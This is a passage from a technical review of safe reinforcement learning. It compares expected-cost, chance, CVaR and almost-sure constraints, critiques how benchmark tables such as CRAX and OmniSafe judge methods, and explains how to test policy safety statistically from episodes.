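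The training code distorts the requirement less than the formula suggests. It averages costs over short stretches of 24 or 32 steps from all parts of an episode, so late violations keep most of their weight. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety the robots achieved. In humanoid walking, the constrained policies had far fewer episodes with a violation than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, and earned comparable reward. The constraint may have had little effect on reward because a humanoid has to stay upright to walk at all. On a squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour was about as safe as the constrained method and earned similar reward, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

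### Constraining the probability directly

A method that works directly with the failure probability avoids the reward lost by using an inequality to bound it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* shows how to compute the gradient of the probability that a whole episode stays safe. In the basic version, every action gets a credit of 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, and training makes actions with credit more likely. This gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy, because one unsafe step at the end removes the credit from every good action before it. A second version reduces the noise by replacing the outcome of the remaining steps with a learned estimate of the chance of staying safe.

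The paper tested both versions on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, with a target of 95 per cent safe episodes. Over ten training runs with 200 test episodes each, the basic version was safe in 93.3 per cent of episodes and the second version in 95.3 per cent. A Lagrangian method with a cumulative constraint was safe in 89.0 per cent of episodes, with about the same reward as the basic version. On CarGoal1, a navigation task, the second version was safe in 99.1 per cent of episodes with a reward of 14.6, while the Lagrangian method was safe in 89.4 per cent with a reward of 7.9.

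The paper explains these results by its theorem that the chance constraint allows at least as much reward as the strict per-step limit, but the numbers don't fit that explanation. An overly strict limit should make a policy safer than necessary, whereas the Lagrangian policies were less safe than the target and also earned less on CarGoal1. A policy that met the strict limit would be safe in at least 95 per cent of episodes, so these policies either broke that limit or had a looser one. The CarGoal1 comparison also used different learning algorithms, so the gap is weak evidence of how much reward is lost by using the per-step limit.

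*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024), a later study by two of the same researchers, found the opposite pattern in reward. It compared three safety signals on six simulated tasks with 200-step episodes and a target of 95 per cent safe episodes. Depending on the signal, the policy receives a bonus at each step if that step was safe, if the last six steps were all safe, or if the whole episode was safe. Each cell below gives the reward, followed by the percentage of safe episodes.

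| Task | Single step | Six-step window | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 374; 60% | 380; 87% | 3; 61% |
| CarRun | 241; 56% | 230; 88% | 71; 87% |
| BallCircle | 103; 63% | 143; 84% | 18; 81% |
| CarCircle | 55; 75% | 64; 82% | 27; 96% |
| BallReach | 0.93; 66% | 1.48; 80% | −0.66; 76% |
| CarReach | 1.18; 89% | 1.69; 88% | 0.01; 97% |

The whole-episode version earned the least reward on all six tasks, although in theory it should allow the most because it uses no inequality. On BallRun it earned 3, compared with 374 for the single-step version, and was about equally safe. Chen and Paternain attribute the low reward to the noisy gradient, which gets worse as episodes get longer. Only two of the 18 combinations reached the 95 per cent safety target, and both used the whole-episode version.

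The six-step window beat both other signals on reward and safety in the three Ball tasks. Chen and Paternain present it as a compromise that lies closer to the chance constraint than the single-step limit does. But one unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes six overlapping windows unsafe, so their derived limit on unsafe windows is stricter there than the limit on unsafe steps. In all three versions, the algorithm as written also adjusts λ by comparing whole-episode safety with 95 per cent. The window therefore probably does better because its signal is easier to learn from, not because its requirement is less cautious. The reported spreads come from the last 100 points of a running average, so they do not measure variation between seeds.

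### Canary and its competitors

Tangri and Calliess compared the direct, CVaR and Cantelli approaches on the same tasks, all aimed at the same chance constraint with ε = 2 per cent. Their own method, Canary, keeps CPO's small constrained updates but requires the policy to meet Cantelli's condition. This takes an estimate of the mean of C² as well as the mean of C. If y_t is the cost accumulated before step t, then

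C² = Σ (c_t² + 2 y_t c_t).

Each term depends on the current cost and the cost so far, so Canary can use the terms as a second cost signal once state augmentation adds the cost so far to the observation. When no small update can meet Cantelli's condition, Canary updates the policy towards meeting it, first bringing the mean cost within the budget if necessary.

The study used three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a battery, and each action uses part of an energy budget of 150. In PointGoal, a robot travels to a target among hazards, with a budget of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid, and each visit to an icy tile counts 1 toward a budget of 5.5.

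The baselines were CPO, CPPO, CVaR-CPO and PPO without a constraint. CPO used the yes-or-no overrun cost described earlier, so it constrained the overrun probability directly. CPPO is a Lagrangian method with a CVaR constraint, and CVaR-CPO handles the same constraint with a CPO-style update. The table gives means over 30 seeds during the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt: overruns | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: overruns | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: overruns | IcyLake: reward |
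|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

Canary is the only method whose mean overrun rate was clearly below 2 per cent on every task. All 30 of its seeds met the limit on EcoAnt, but only 26 did on each of the other tasks. On IcyLake, the standard error of 0.7 percentage points means that at least one seed overran far more often than the mean rate of 1.6 per cent. CVaR-CPO also had 26 seeds within the limit on PointGoal, but only 16 on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt.

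These rewards do not show how much a chance constraint reduces reward. On EcoAnt, Canary earned 122 less than CPO, but CPO broke the 2 per cent limit and Canary stayed far inside it. The best reward at exactly 2 per cent could lie between the two or above both, and Tangri and Calliess do not report it. Much of the drop from PPO's reward of 1,321 probably comes from the battery budget itself, because CPO earned less than a sixth of that while still exceeding the budget too often.

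IcyLake gives a clearer comparison because CVaR-CPO's mean overrun rate was almost exactly 2 per cent. Canary earned 28 per cent less reward and overran in 1.6 per cent of episodes. On average, this extra margin would not have helped a user who wanted only the chance constraint, though Canary kept more seeds within the limit. On PointGoal, the standard errors of the two rewards are 0.6 and 2.0, too large to show that CVaR-CPO earned more.

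### Where Canary's extra caution comes from

Tangri and Calliess also separate the caution due to Cantelli's inequality from the caution due to the optimizer. If a seed ends well within Cantelli's condition, the optimizer has left permitted cost unused. If it ends up violating the condition but still overruns in less than 2 per cent of episodes, its remaining margin comes from the inequality alone.

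On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended without meeting the condition, which requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations from the budget. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, so all of Canary's extra caution on these tasks comes from the inequality. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds ended up meeting the condition, so the optimizer added further caution. In a separate IcyLake test with a budget of 15 and 500 seeds, the overrun rate settled between a quarter and a half of each limit the researchers set.

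Canary did better on EcoAnt and PointGoal than its guarantee requires because the policies' cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case. At 6.1 standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality guarantees an overrun rate of at most 1/(1 + 6.1²), or 2.6 per cent, and at 5.0 it guarantees at most 3.8 per cent. Both bounds are above the 2 per cent limit, so the same optimizer could exceed that limit on a task with a cost distribution closer to the worst case.

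The actual costs did not follow a Gaussian distribution. If they had, they would have exceeded the budget with a probability of about one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess found that the real rates were 2 million and 30,000 times those predictions, so a designer who assumed a Gaussian distribution would badly underestimate the risk of exceeding the budget.

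This does not prove that the Gaussian margin of 2.05 would fail at ε = 2 per cent. A distribution can have a heavy far tail and still have 98 per cent of episodes within two standard deviations of the mean. The delivery robot's costs lie within 2.05 standard deviations of their mean in exactly 98 per cent of episodes, even though the other 2 per cent lie nearly seven standard deviations above the mean. The right margin depends on the cost distribution near the chosen tail level, which the mean and standard deviation do not determine.

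### Why the CVaR methods broke a looser limit

On EcoAnt, CVaR-CPO overran in 3.8 per cent of episodes and CPPO in 4.8 per cent. These rates violate the chance constraint, which any policy that meets the CVaR constraint would satisfy, so on average neither method's policies met its own constraint. The cause is optimization or estimation error. CPO constrained the overrun probability directly but still overran on all three tasks, for the same reason.

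Poor tuning does not seem to explain CPPO's results. CPPO was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess chose by search. On IcyLake, all 12 combinations they tried gave overrun rates between 32 and 37 per cent, even with the multiplier λ at its maximum. On EcoAnt, strengthening the constraint's response lowered the overrun rate to about twice the limit, but strengthening it further made training unstable and reward collapsed.

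Tangri and Calliess propose an explanation based on relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. When it is high, the estimate is mostly noise. They prove that, for N independent episodes, the relative variance of the constraint and its gradient grows in proportion to the following quantities.

| What the method estimates | Episodes that carry information | Relative variance grows like |
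|---|---|---|
| Overrun probability p | Those that exceed the budget | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | The worst fraction ε | 1/(εN) |
| Mean and variance, for Cantelli | The fraction f with any cost at all | 1/(fN) |

In a batch of 100 episodes with ε = 2 per cent, CVaR depends on about two episodes. If the true overrun probability is 0.2 per cent, 82 batches in 100 contain no overrun, so the direct estimate of that probability is usually zero. Cantelli's condition uses the whole batch, and on EcoAnt almost every episode consumes some energy. In a 30-seed test on IcyLake, the relative variance rose for CPO and CVaR-CPO as ε shrank but stayed flat for Canary.

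Canary loses this advantage when costs are rare. If a robot touches an obstacle in only 1 per cent of deliveries, the mean and variance depend on the same few episodes as the CVaR at ε = 2 per cent. The proof also assumes that squared costs do not vary too widely among the episodes with a nonzero cost. A very rare and very large cost breaks this assumption, because a single episode can then dominate the estimated variance. CVaR is also not always hard to estimate. When costs have a fixed maximum and the policy stays clearly within the budget, the relative variance of the CVaR value can shrink with ε, although that of its gradient still grows.

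Noise can push an estimate in either direction, so relative variance alone does not explain why CPO, CPPO and CVaR-CPO so often erred on the unsafe side. The results show, however, that a looser constraint may be harder to enforce than a stricter one. At small ε, Canary's conservative inequality lowers reward but produces estimates that the optimizer can use.

### No single exchange rate

In the study by Tangri and Calliess, Canary earned 40 per cent of CPO's reward on EcoAnt, 33 per cent on PointGoal and 70 per cent on IcyLake, with the same ε throughout. Even with perfect optimization and estimation, the reward lost by adopting a stricter definition would vary between tasks, because it depends on the shape of the cost distribution.

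Suppose a robot can work at any intensity m. An ordinary episode uses m units of energy and earns a reward of m. The energy budget is 150 units, and ε = 2 per cent. The table gives the highest reward in four cases. In the first, every episode uses exactly m units. In the second, energy use follows a bell curve around m with a standard deviation of 10. In the third and fourth, a fault in 1 per cent of episodes adds 20 and 500 units respectively, without changing the reward.

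| Requirement | Constant cost | Bell curve | Fault adds 20 | Fault adds 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 150 | 150 | 149.8 | 145 |
| Chance constraint | 150 | 129.5 | 150 | 150 |
| CVaR | 150 | 125.8 | 140 | No solution |
| Almost-sure | 150 | No solution | 130 | No solution |
| Cantelli's condition | 150 | 80 | 135.9 | No solution |

Moving from expected cost to CVaR does not change the reward in the first case, lowers it by 24.2 in the second and by 9.8 in the third, and makes the task impossible in the fourth. Moving from expected cost to a chance constraint lowers the reward by 20.5 under the bell curve but raises it by 5 when the fault adds 500, because the chance constraint does not limit the size of sufficiently rare overruns. Using Cantelli's condition to guarantee the chance constraint lowers the reward by a further 49.5 under the bell curve and 14.1 when the fault adds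 20. The reward lost on one benchmark therefore does not predict the loss on a task whose costs have a different distribution, even if both tasks have the same budget and tail level.

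## How benchmark tables mislead

Most benchmark tables apply the same safety test to every method, regardless of the requirement each was designed to meet. The test is usually whether the mean episode cost stays within the budget. The meaning of the result depends on whether this test is weaker or stricter than the method's own requirement.

| Method's own requirement | Test in the table | If the policy fails | If the policy passes |
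|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | Mean cost (weaker) | It breaks its own requirement too | It may or may not meet its own requirement |
| Expected cost | No overruns (stricter) | It may still meet its own requirement | It meets its own requirement too |

This holds only when the requirement and the test use the same cost and budget. It doesn't extend to expected-cost and chance constraints, because neither implies the other.

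### A strict method that fails a weak test

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that runs simulated robots on graphics processors. It has eight tasks, such as steering past hazards or walking under a low ceiling, each with three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 cases. They trained every method with ten seeds and measured the final policies over 128 test episodes. In each case, a method counts as safe if its mean episode cost is below 25, and the safe method with the most reward gets a "win".

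| Method | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward with a fixed weight | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian method | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Tracks the remaining budget and penalizes overruns | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 71% | 8 |
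| FOCOPS | Limits expected cost in each small policy update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

PPOSauté was safe in only 6 of the 24 cases. Sauté RL's harder goal, keeping the cost of every episode at or below 25, does not excuse this score, because meeting that goal would also keep the mean at or below 25. The failures in the other 18 cases must come from the settings or from training.

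The appendix lists a budget discount of 0.99 for PPOSauté, where Sootla and colleagues used 1. At 0.99, the method penalizes an episode only once its discounted cost exceeds 25. A steady cost of 0.25 per step never exceeds that threshold, yet it adds up to 250 over 1,000 steps, ten times the limit in the test. If the costs in the 18 failing cases were spread evenly over full-length episodes, all 18 would stay within the discounted budget. The largest mean cost among them, 480.5 over 2,000 steps, would have a discounted total of 24.

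The multipliers and penalties in PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS respond to a limit of 25 divided by the episode length, which matches the undiscounted test. Of the five methods, only PPOSauté had the disadvantage of training against a different budget from the one in the table.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the discount, using three seeds per setting. The table shows results on the easiest level of Point Goal, where a robot drives between goals in a field of hazards. The second column gives the steady cost the budget would allow over the task's 1,000 steps.

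| Budget discount | Steady cost allowed | Reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,250 | 36.9 | 99.8 |
| 0.99 | 250 | 34.6 | 93.6 |
| 0.999 | 40 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Unconstrained PPO had a mean cost of 100.4 on this task, so the first two settings gave PPOSauté little incentive to behave differently from PPO. At a discount of 0.999, it became safe but stopped reaching goals, which looks like a failure of training because the policy incurred almost none of the cost it was allowed. The sweep did not include a discount of 1. Strengthening the penalty from 1 to 20 instead lowered the mean cost to 12.2, but the reward fell to −11.2.

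PPOSauté's results also varied widely between experiments with the same listed settings. On the easiest level of Point Push, its mean cost was 48.4 in the three-seed sweep and 244.3 in the main results.

The formal constraint in *CRAX* also differs from the test. It limits expected discounted cost to 25 from every state, while the test averages undiscounted cost over episodes. A policy with a steady cost of 0.2 per step meets the constraint with a discounted cost of 20 but fails the test with a cost of 200 over 1,000 steps. Another policy might have a cost of 1 in each of the first 40 steps of one episode in ten, and no other cost. It passes the test with a mean of 4, but if those episodes begin in a recognizably different state, the expected discounted cost from that state is 33, which breaks the constraint.

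### Close calls and large failures

The percentage of safe cases counts every failure equally, however far the mean cost exceeds the budget of 25. PPOPID failed five times, with mean costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while PPOSauté's failures had mean costs between 35.1 and 480.5. Lagrangian methods such as PPOPID push the mean cost towards the budget, so small random errors decide whether it lands just above or just below.

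These errors also decide which method wins. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned the most reward of the constrained methods, 37.2, but its mean cost was 25.1, so the win went to PPOLag, with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS got two of its own six wins the same way, on tasks where CRPO earned more reward but had mean costs of 25.0 and 25.3.

A stricter definition of safety could explain why a method wins few comparisons, because an almost-surely safe policy may have to give up reward that an expected-cost policy can keep. PPOSauté's single win is not evidence of this effect, since its budget was looser than the other methods'. Tuning can also change how methods rank. In another three-seed sweep, Tomilin and colleagues reduced PPO's clipping range, which limits how much each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPOLag's reward on Point Push rose from 25.3 to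 81.2 at almost the same cost. FOCOPS, which won that task in the main results, had a reward of 50.3 in the same sweep at its standard settings.

### Loose methods judged by a strict test

The experiments in *Sauté RL* have the opposite mismatch. Sootla and colleagues compared their method with CPO and Lagrangian TRPO, which both constrain expected cost. The Sauté version they tested also builds on TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm with no safety constraint. The main tests used five seeds and 100 episodes per policy, and box plots show the whole spread of episode costs.

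On the double pendulum, CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met their limit only on average, and some of their episodes looked like those of unconstrained TRPO. Sauté TRPO had the best overall results. The designers deliberately linked task performance to safety cost in this environment, so it demonstrates well what a limit on the mean permits. Neither baseline is meant to keep every episode under the limit, so the overruns do not show that either one failed.

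Another comparison used costs recorded during training. In Reacher, a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and the cost budget was 10. The version of Point Goal used here had a fixed unsafe region near the goal and a budget of 20. The table gives the mean episode cost and two percentiles.

| Method | Reacher: mean | Reacher: 90th | Reacher: 99th | Point Goal: mean | Point Goal: 90th | Point Goal: 99th |
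|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On Reacher, the number of methods that pass depends on which column you read. All five constrained methods have a mean within the limit of 10, but only Sauté TRPO has a 90th percentile within it. CPO's constraint applies to the mean, which was 9.95, almost exactly at the limit. Sauté TRPO's extra safety came with only a slightly lower average task score, −61.35 against −60.88 for CPO.

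On Point Goal, unconstrained TRPO already met the limit on mean cost because Sootla and colleagues had set the budget at about TRPO's average. The constraint therefore did not require the expected-cost methods to reduce cost. Their means were slightly higher than TRPO's, and all four methods had the same 90th percentile of 52. A test cannot show how well an expected-cost method reduces cost if an unconstrained method already meets the budget.

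High tail costs do count against the CVaR baseline, because its constraint limited the mean cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes. That mean is at least the 99th percentile, which was 17.41 on Reacher and 33.02 on Point Goal, so the baseline broke its own limit on both tasks. Its 99th percentile on Reacher was the highest of any constrained method. These violations come from the training or the tail estimate, not from the CVaR definition of safety.

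Sauté TRPO did not fully meet its own standard either. Sootla and colleagues report that a few test episodes went over the budget in the Safety Gym tasks (Point Goal and a version with a car). The percentiles in the table do not reflect these episodes. On Point Goal, the 99th percentile of cost is zero but the mean is 0.19, so at most about 1 per cent of episodes account for all the cost, averaging about 19 or more each.

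The researchers also tuned the methods unequally. On the Safety Gym tasks, they tuned Sauté TRPO and settled on 10,000 steps per update, but left TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO at their default settings, which use 1,000. On the double pendulum and Reacher, they tuned Lagrangian TRPO instead. The safety discount also varied for the other methods but stayed fixed for Sauté TRPO. The rows therefore differ in several ways besides the definition of safe.

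### One navigation study, three rankings

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* compares seven methods on a simulated wheeled robot that drives to a goal among eight obstacles. Its own method, VIA, uses a CVaR constraint on the worst 10 per cent of episodes. All the methods are built on the same learning algorithm, TD3, and use the same network size, which removes some of the differences that complicate other comparisons.

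| Method | Constraint | Mean cost | Collisions | Verified states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | – | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| TD7 | None | – | 12.0% | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 3.52 | 36.0% | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 1.79 | 12.0% | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.22 | 24.0% | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |

The last column comes from a check after training. For each state the robot visited, the researchers computed the range of actions the policy could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine actions from that range and counted the state as verified if none led to a collision before the next decision.

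RCPO ranks first by mean cost, while VIA ranks first by collisions and verified states. Unconstrained TD3 ranks second by verified states, ahead of RCPO, even though it crashed nearly four times as often. This can happen because a robot can spend most of its time in safe states and still drive into something at the end.

The gap between cost and safety can be explained more simply by how cost is counted than by the study's explanation that averages hide rare dangers. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and the episode ends in a collision if the robot comes within 0.4 metres. A careful robot that spends ten steps squeezing past an obstacle has a cost of 10, while one that drives straight at it may add only 1 or 2 before the episode ends. If each collision adds 2, a collision rate of 4 per cent adds just 0.08 to the mean cost. Switching from the mean to CVaR would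 not correct this, because CVaR is calculated from the same episode costs.

The type of constraint a method uses does not predict its collision rate. RCPO and SAC-Lagrangian both limit expected cost, but RCPO collided in 4 per cent of runs and SAC-Lagrangian in 36 per cent. Among the CVaR methods, the rate ranged from 1.7 to 24 per cent. The study attributes SAC-Lagrangian's collisions to ignoring tail risk, but RCPO also ignores tail risk and collided far less often.

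VIA's label also describes its training only loosely. Its multiplier update adds the mean episode cost to an estimate of the VaR and compares the sum with the limit. For the delivery robot, this sum would be 12, whereas the mean cost of the worst 5 per cent of deliveries is 30.

The test set is too small to settle the closest comparisons. It has ten pairs of start and goal positions and five seeds, which gives 50 runs if each policy drives each route once per seed. RCPO's 4 per cent crash rate would then mean two crashes. VIA's 1.7 per cent is impossible with 50 runs, because each crash adds 2 percentage points, but it matches one crash in 60. The differences between VIA and RCPO, and between CVaR-CPO at 24 per cent and unconstrained TD3 at 15 per cent, could easily be chance. The gaps within each family, between RCPO and SAC-Lagrangian and between VIA and CVaR-CPO, are larger and more convincing.

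Comparing versions of VIA gives better evidence about the effect of the definition, because only the share of worst episodes covered by the constraint changed. VIA crashed in 12 per cent of runs when the constraint covered the worst 90 per cent of episodes, 10 per cent when it covered the worst half, and 1.7 per cent when it covered the worst tenth, though these samples are small. The strictest version crashed in 8 per cent of 500 trials with a physical robot.

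### What the standard libraries report

Many published comparisons use the same tasks and code, so their tables share the same conventions. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the most widely used sets of tasks, along with 16 algorithms. Its formal constraint limits expected discounted cost, averaged over starting states.

OmniSafe, another library, publishes results for many algorithms on these tasks. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* reports each algorithm's mean reward and cost with standard deviations, using a cost limit of 25 for all of them. The algorithms include Lagrangian methods, Sauté methods and methods that cut episodes short, but the table has no column for overruns or tail costs. The costs must be undiscounted, at least in the running tasks, because some exceed 900, and a cost of at most 1 per step cannot total more than 100 with a discount factor of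 0.99.

In these results, PPOSauté keeps its mean cost within the budget of 25 on 12 of 14 tasks, and PPOLag does so on 8. *CRAX* reports the opposite ranking, with PPOLag safe in 96 per cent of cases and PPOSauté in 25 per cent. The two sources use the same budget and the same kind of safety column, but different tasks, code and amounts of training. A reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about almost-sure constraints in general.

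OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of all training episodes, not just their mean, for a few methods on four tasks. It considers both the largest violations and how often the cost stays below the limit. PPOLag's costs swing widely, while PPOSauté has smaller extremes and more episodes within the limit. Episode costs are closer than the mean to what an almost-sure constraint restricts, but these plots describe training, not the final policy.

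However, the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. For the delivery robot, this filter would remove every cost above about 28, including all the 60-step jams, leaving 10 as the highest cost.

### Signs of a mismatched table

A reader can often detect a mismatch from the published numbers, without running any code.

- **The constrained quantity has no column.** The navigation study trains three methods to limit CVaR but reports no CVaR for any of them, so a reader cannot check whether they met their own requirement.
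- **The unconstrained baseline passes.** In *CRAX*, plain PPO has two wins, as many as PPOLag, because its mean cost happened to be below 25 on those tasks. Such a task compares how well methods earn reward and says little about their handling of the constraint.
- **The safe methods do nothing.** On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to move forward with restricted feet off the ground, P3O won with a reward of 0.1. Unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. In the OmniSafe results, PPOSauté stayed within the limit on two button-pressing tasks with negative rewards.
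- **The cost equals the limit with no spread.** OmniSafe lists a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 for methods with early termination on several tasks. These methods end an episode when its cost reaches the limit, so the number reflects when the episode stopped. It is a fair result only if the real machine can also stop safely at that point.
- **The spread is too wide for an almost-sure limit.** If every episode cost C lies between 0 and d, then C² is at most dC. With a mean of μ, the variance is therefore at most dμ − μ², and the standard deviation is at most √(μ(d − μ)).

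The last check works even when it is unclear whether the spread is over episodes or seeds, because averages of costs between 0 and d also lie between 0 and d. A standard deviation calculated from a few values can slightly exceed the bound, so only a clear excess counts.

OmniSafe reports a cost of 20.04 ± 21.91 for PPOSauté on one version of Point Goal, where the limit is 25. If every episode had stayed within the limit, the standard deviation could be at most √(20.04 × 4.96), or about 10, so some episodes must have exceeded it even though the mean did not. PPOSauté's results clearly fail the same check on three more of the eight navigation tasks, and on another two the mean is over 25. On all six running tasks, the standard deviation is small enough to be consistent with an almost-sure limit. This doesn't prove that no episode exceeded the limit, since a rare overrun is still possible with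 a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 2.

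## Measuring each kind of safety from test episodes

The tester freezes the trained policy, runs n episodes and records the cost of each. The intervals below assume independent episodes, so each episode needs a freshly drawn starting state and fresh random numbers. They also assume that the tester chose n before seeing any results. Many of the examples use n = 128, the number of test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues ran.

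### Mean cost

The average of the costs recorded over n test episodes estimates the expected cost. If s is the standard deviation of those costs, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 s/√n. The delivery robot's episode cost has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8.7, so 128 episodes give an interval of about 2 ± 1.5. Narrowing it to ± 0.5 takes about 1,170 episodes.

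This interval is only reliable if the sample contains costly episodes in roughly the right proportion. The robot jams in 2 per cent of deliveries, so 7.5 per cent of 128-episode tests would contain no jam. A typical test without a jam gives 0.8 ± 0.5, which excludes the true mean. Rarer and larger costs make the interval less reliable. If a policy costs 1,000 in 1 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest, its mean cost is 10, but 28 per cent of tests would record only zeros and produce an interval of zero width.

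Some upper limits hold for any cost distribution, provided the tester knows the largest possible episode cost R. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of

average + R √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step, R is 1,000. At 95 per cent confidence, 128 episodes then add 108 to the average, which is useless against a budget of 25. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, ran 10,000 episodes of a Lagrangian policy on Point Goal and still got an upper limit of 44.28 from an average of 29.28.

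A sharper inequality by Maurer and Pontil uses the observed variance. Its upper limit is

average + s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

With R = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the last term is 71 for 100 episodes and 3.5 for 2,000, even if the costs barely vary. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which trains policies on selected episodes from a fixed dataset, therefore uses 2,000 test episodes per policy. On ten of its fifteen tasks, the upper limit was within the budget for every seed. On CarButton2, every seed had an average cost below the budget of 25, but the highest upper limit was 26.1, so the test was inconclusive.

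For a long-run average cost, the tester can instead discard the start-up period of one long run, divide the rest into blocks, and treat the block averages as the observations. The blocks must be much longer than a typical incident. Otherwise one incident affects neighbouring blocks, which makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### The overrun rate

For a chance constraint, the tester counts the episodes that exceed the budget. If k of n episodes do, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the overrun rate at which a count of k or fewer would have probability δ. With no overruns, that means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

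p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95 per cent confidence, 128 clean episodes show only that the overrun rate is below about 2.3 per cent. The table gives the number of episodes needed to show that the rate is within a given limit.

| Limit on the overrun rate | No overruns | One overrun | Two overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

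The usual normal approximation fails when there are no overruns, because its estimated standard deviation is then zero and its interval has zero width regardless of the number of episodes. GS and colleagues reject the approximation because its intervals too rarely contain the true rate when that rate is near zero.

A policy needs far more testing when its failure rate is close to the permitted limit. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 episodes if none fail, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. They rejected one of their policies, a Lagrangian method on a car navigation task, which failed in 4.60 per cent of 10,000 episodes, because the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was 5.10 per cent. The bound was this high because they had tested the policy under nine noise settings and divided the permitted error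 among them. A single test at 90 per cent confidence would have given a bound of about 4.9 per cent, and the policy would have passed.

GS and colleagues also suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but applying the ordinary limits at each stage invalidates the confidence level. Suppose a tester runs 149 episodes, accepts the policy if none overruns, and extends the test to 236 if exactly one does. A policy with a true overrun rate of 2 per cent would pass 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, and further extensions would raise that figure.

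The same count works for an every-step limit if the tester marks an episode as failed when any step breaks the limit. The 1,000 steps of an episode are not independent trials, because a robot stuck against a bed at one step is probably still stuck at the next. For the minimal-probability objective, the count estimates the policy's failure rate.

### The worst few per cent

To estimate CVaR, the tester sorts the episode costs and averages the highest fraction ε. With 128 episodes and ε = 5 per cent, that fraction is 6.4 episodes, so the tester adds the six highest costs and 0.4 times the seventh, then divides by 6.4.

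Six episodes are too few to estimate CVaR reliably. The delivery robot's true CVaR is 30, but the estimate depends almost entirely on how many jams occur during the test.

| Jams in 128 deliveries | Probability | Typical CVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 18 |
| 2 | 26% | 26 |
| 3 | 22% | 33 |
| 4 or more | 25% | 41 or more |

More than a quarter of such tests would wrongly pass the robot against a budget of 25. Resampling the recorded episodes to get an interval does not solve this, because a sample without jams can never produce a jam.

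*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) explains that, for bounded costs, known error bounds for CVaR shrink in proportion to 1/√(εn), where ε is the tail fraction and n is the number of episodes. By these bounds, estimating CVaR at 5 per cent takes about twenty times as many episodes as estimating the mean to the same precision. The paper also proves a bound that depends on the CVaR itself instead of the full range of costs, which helps when the policy's tail costs are far below the maximum.

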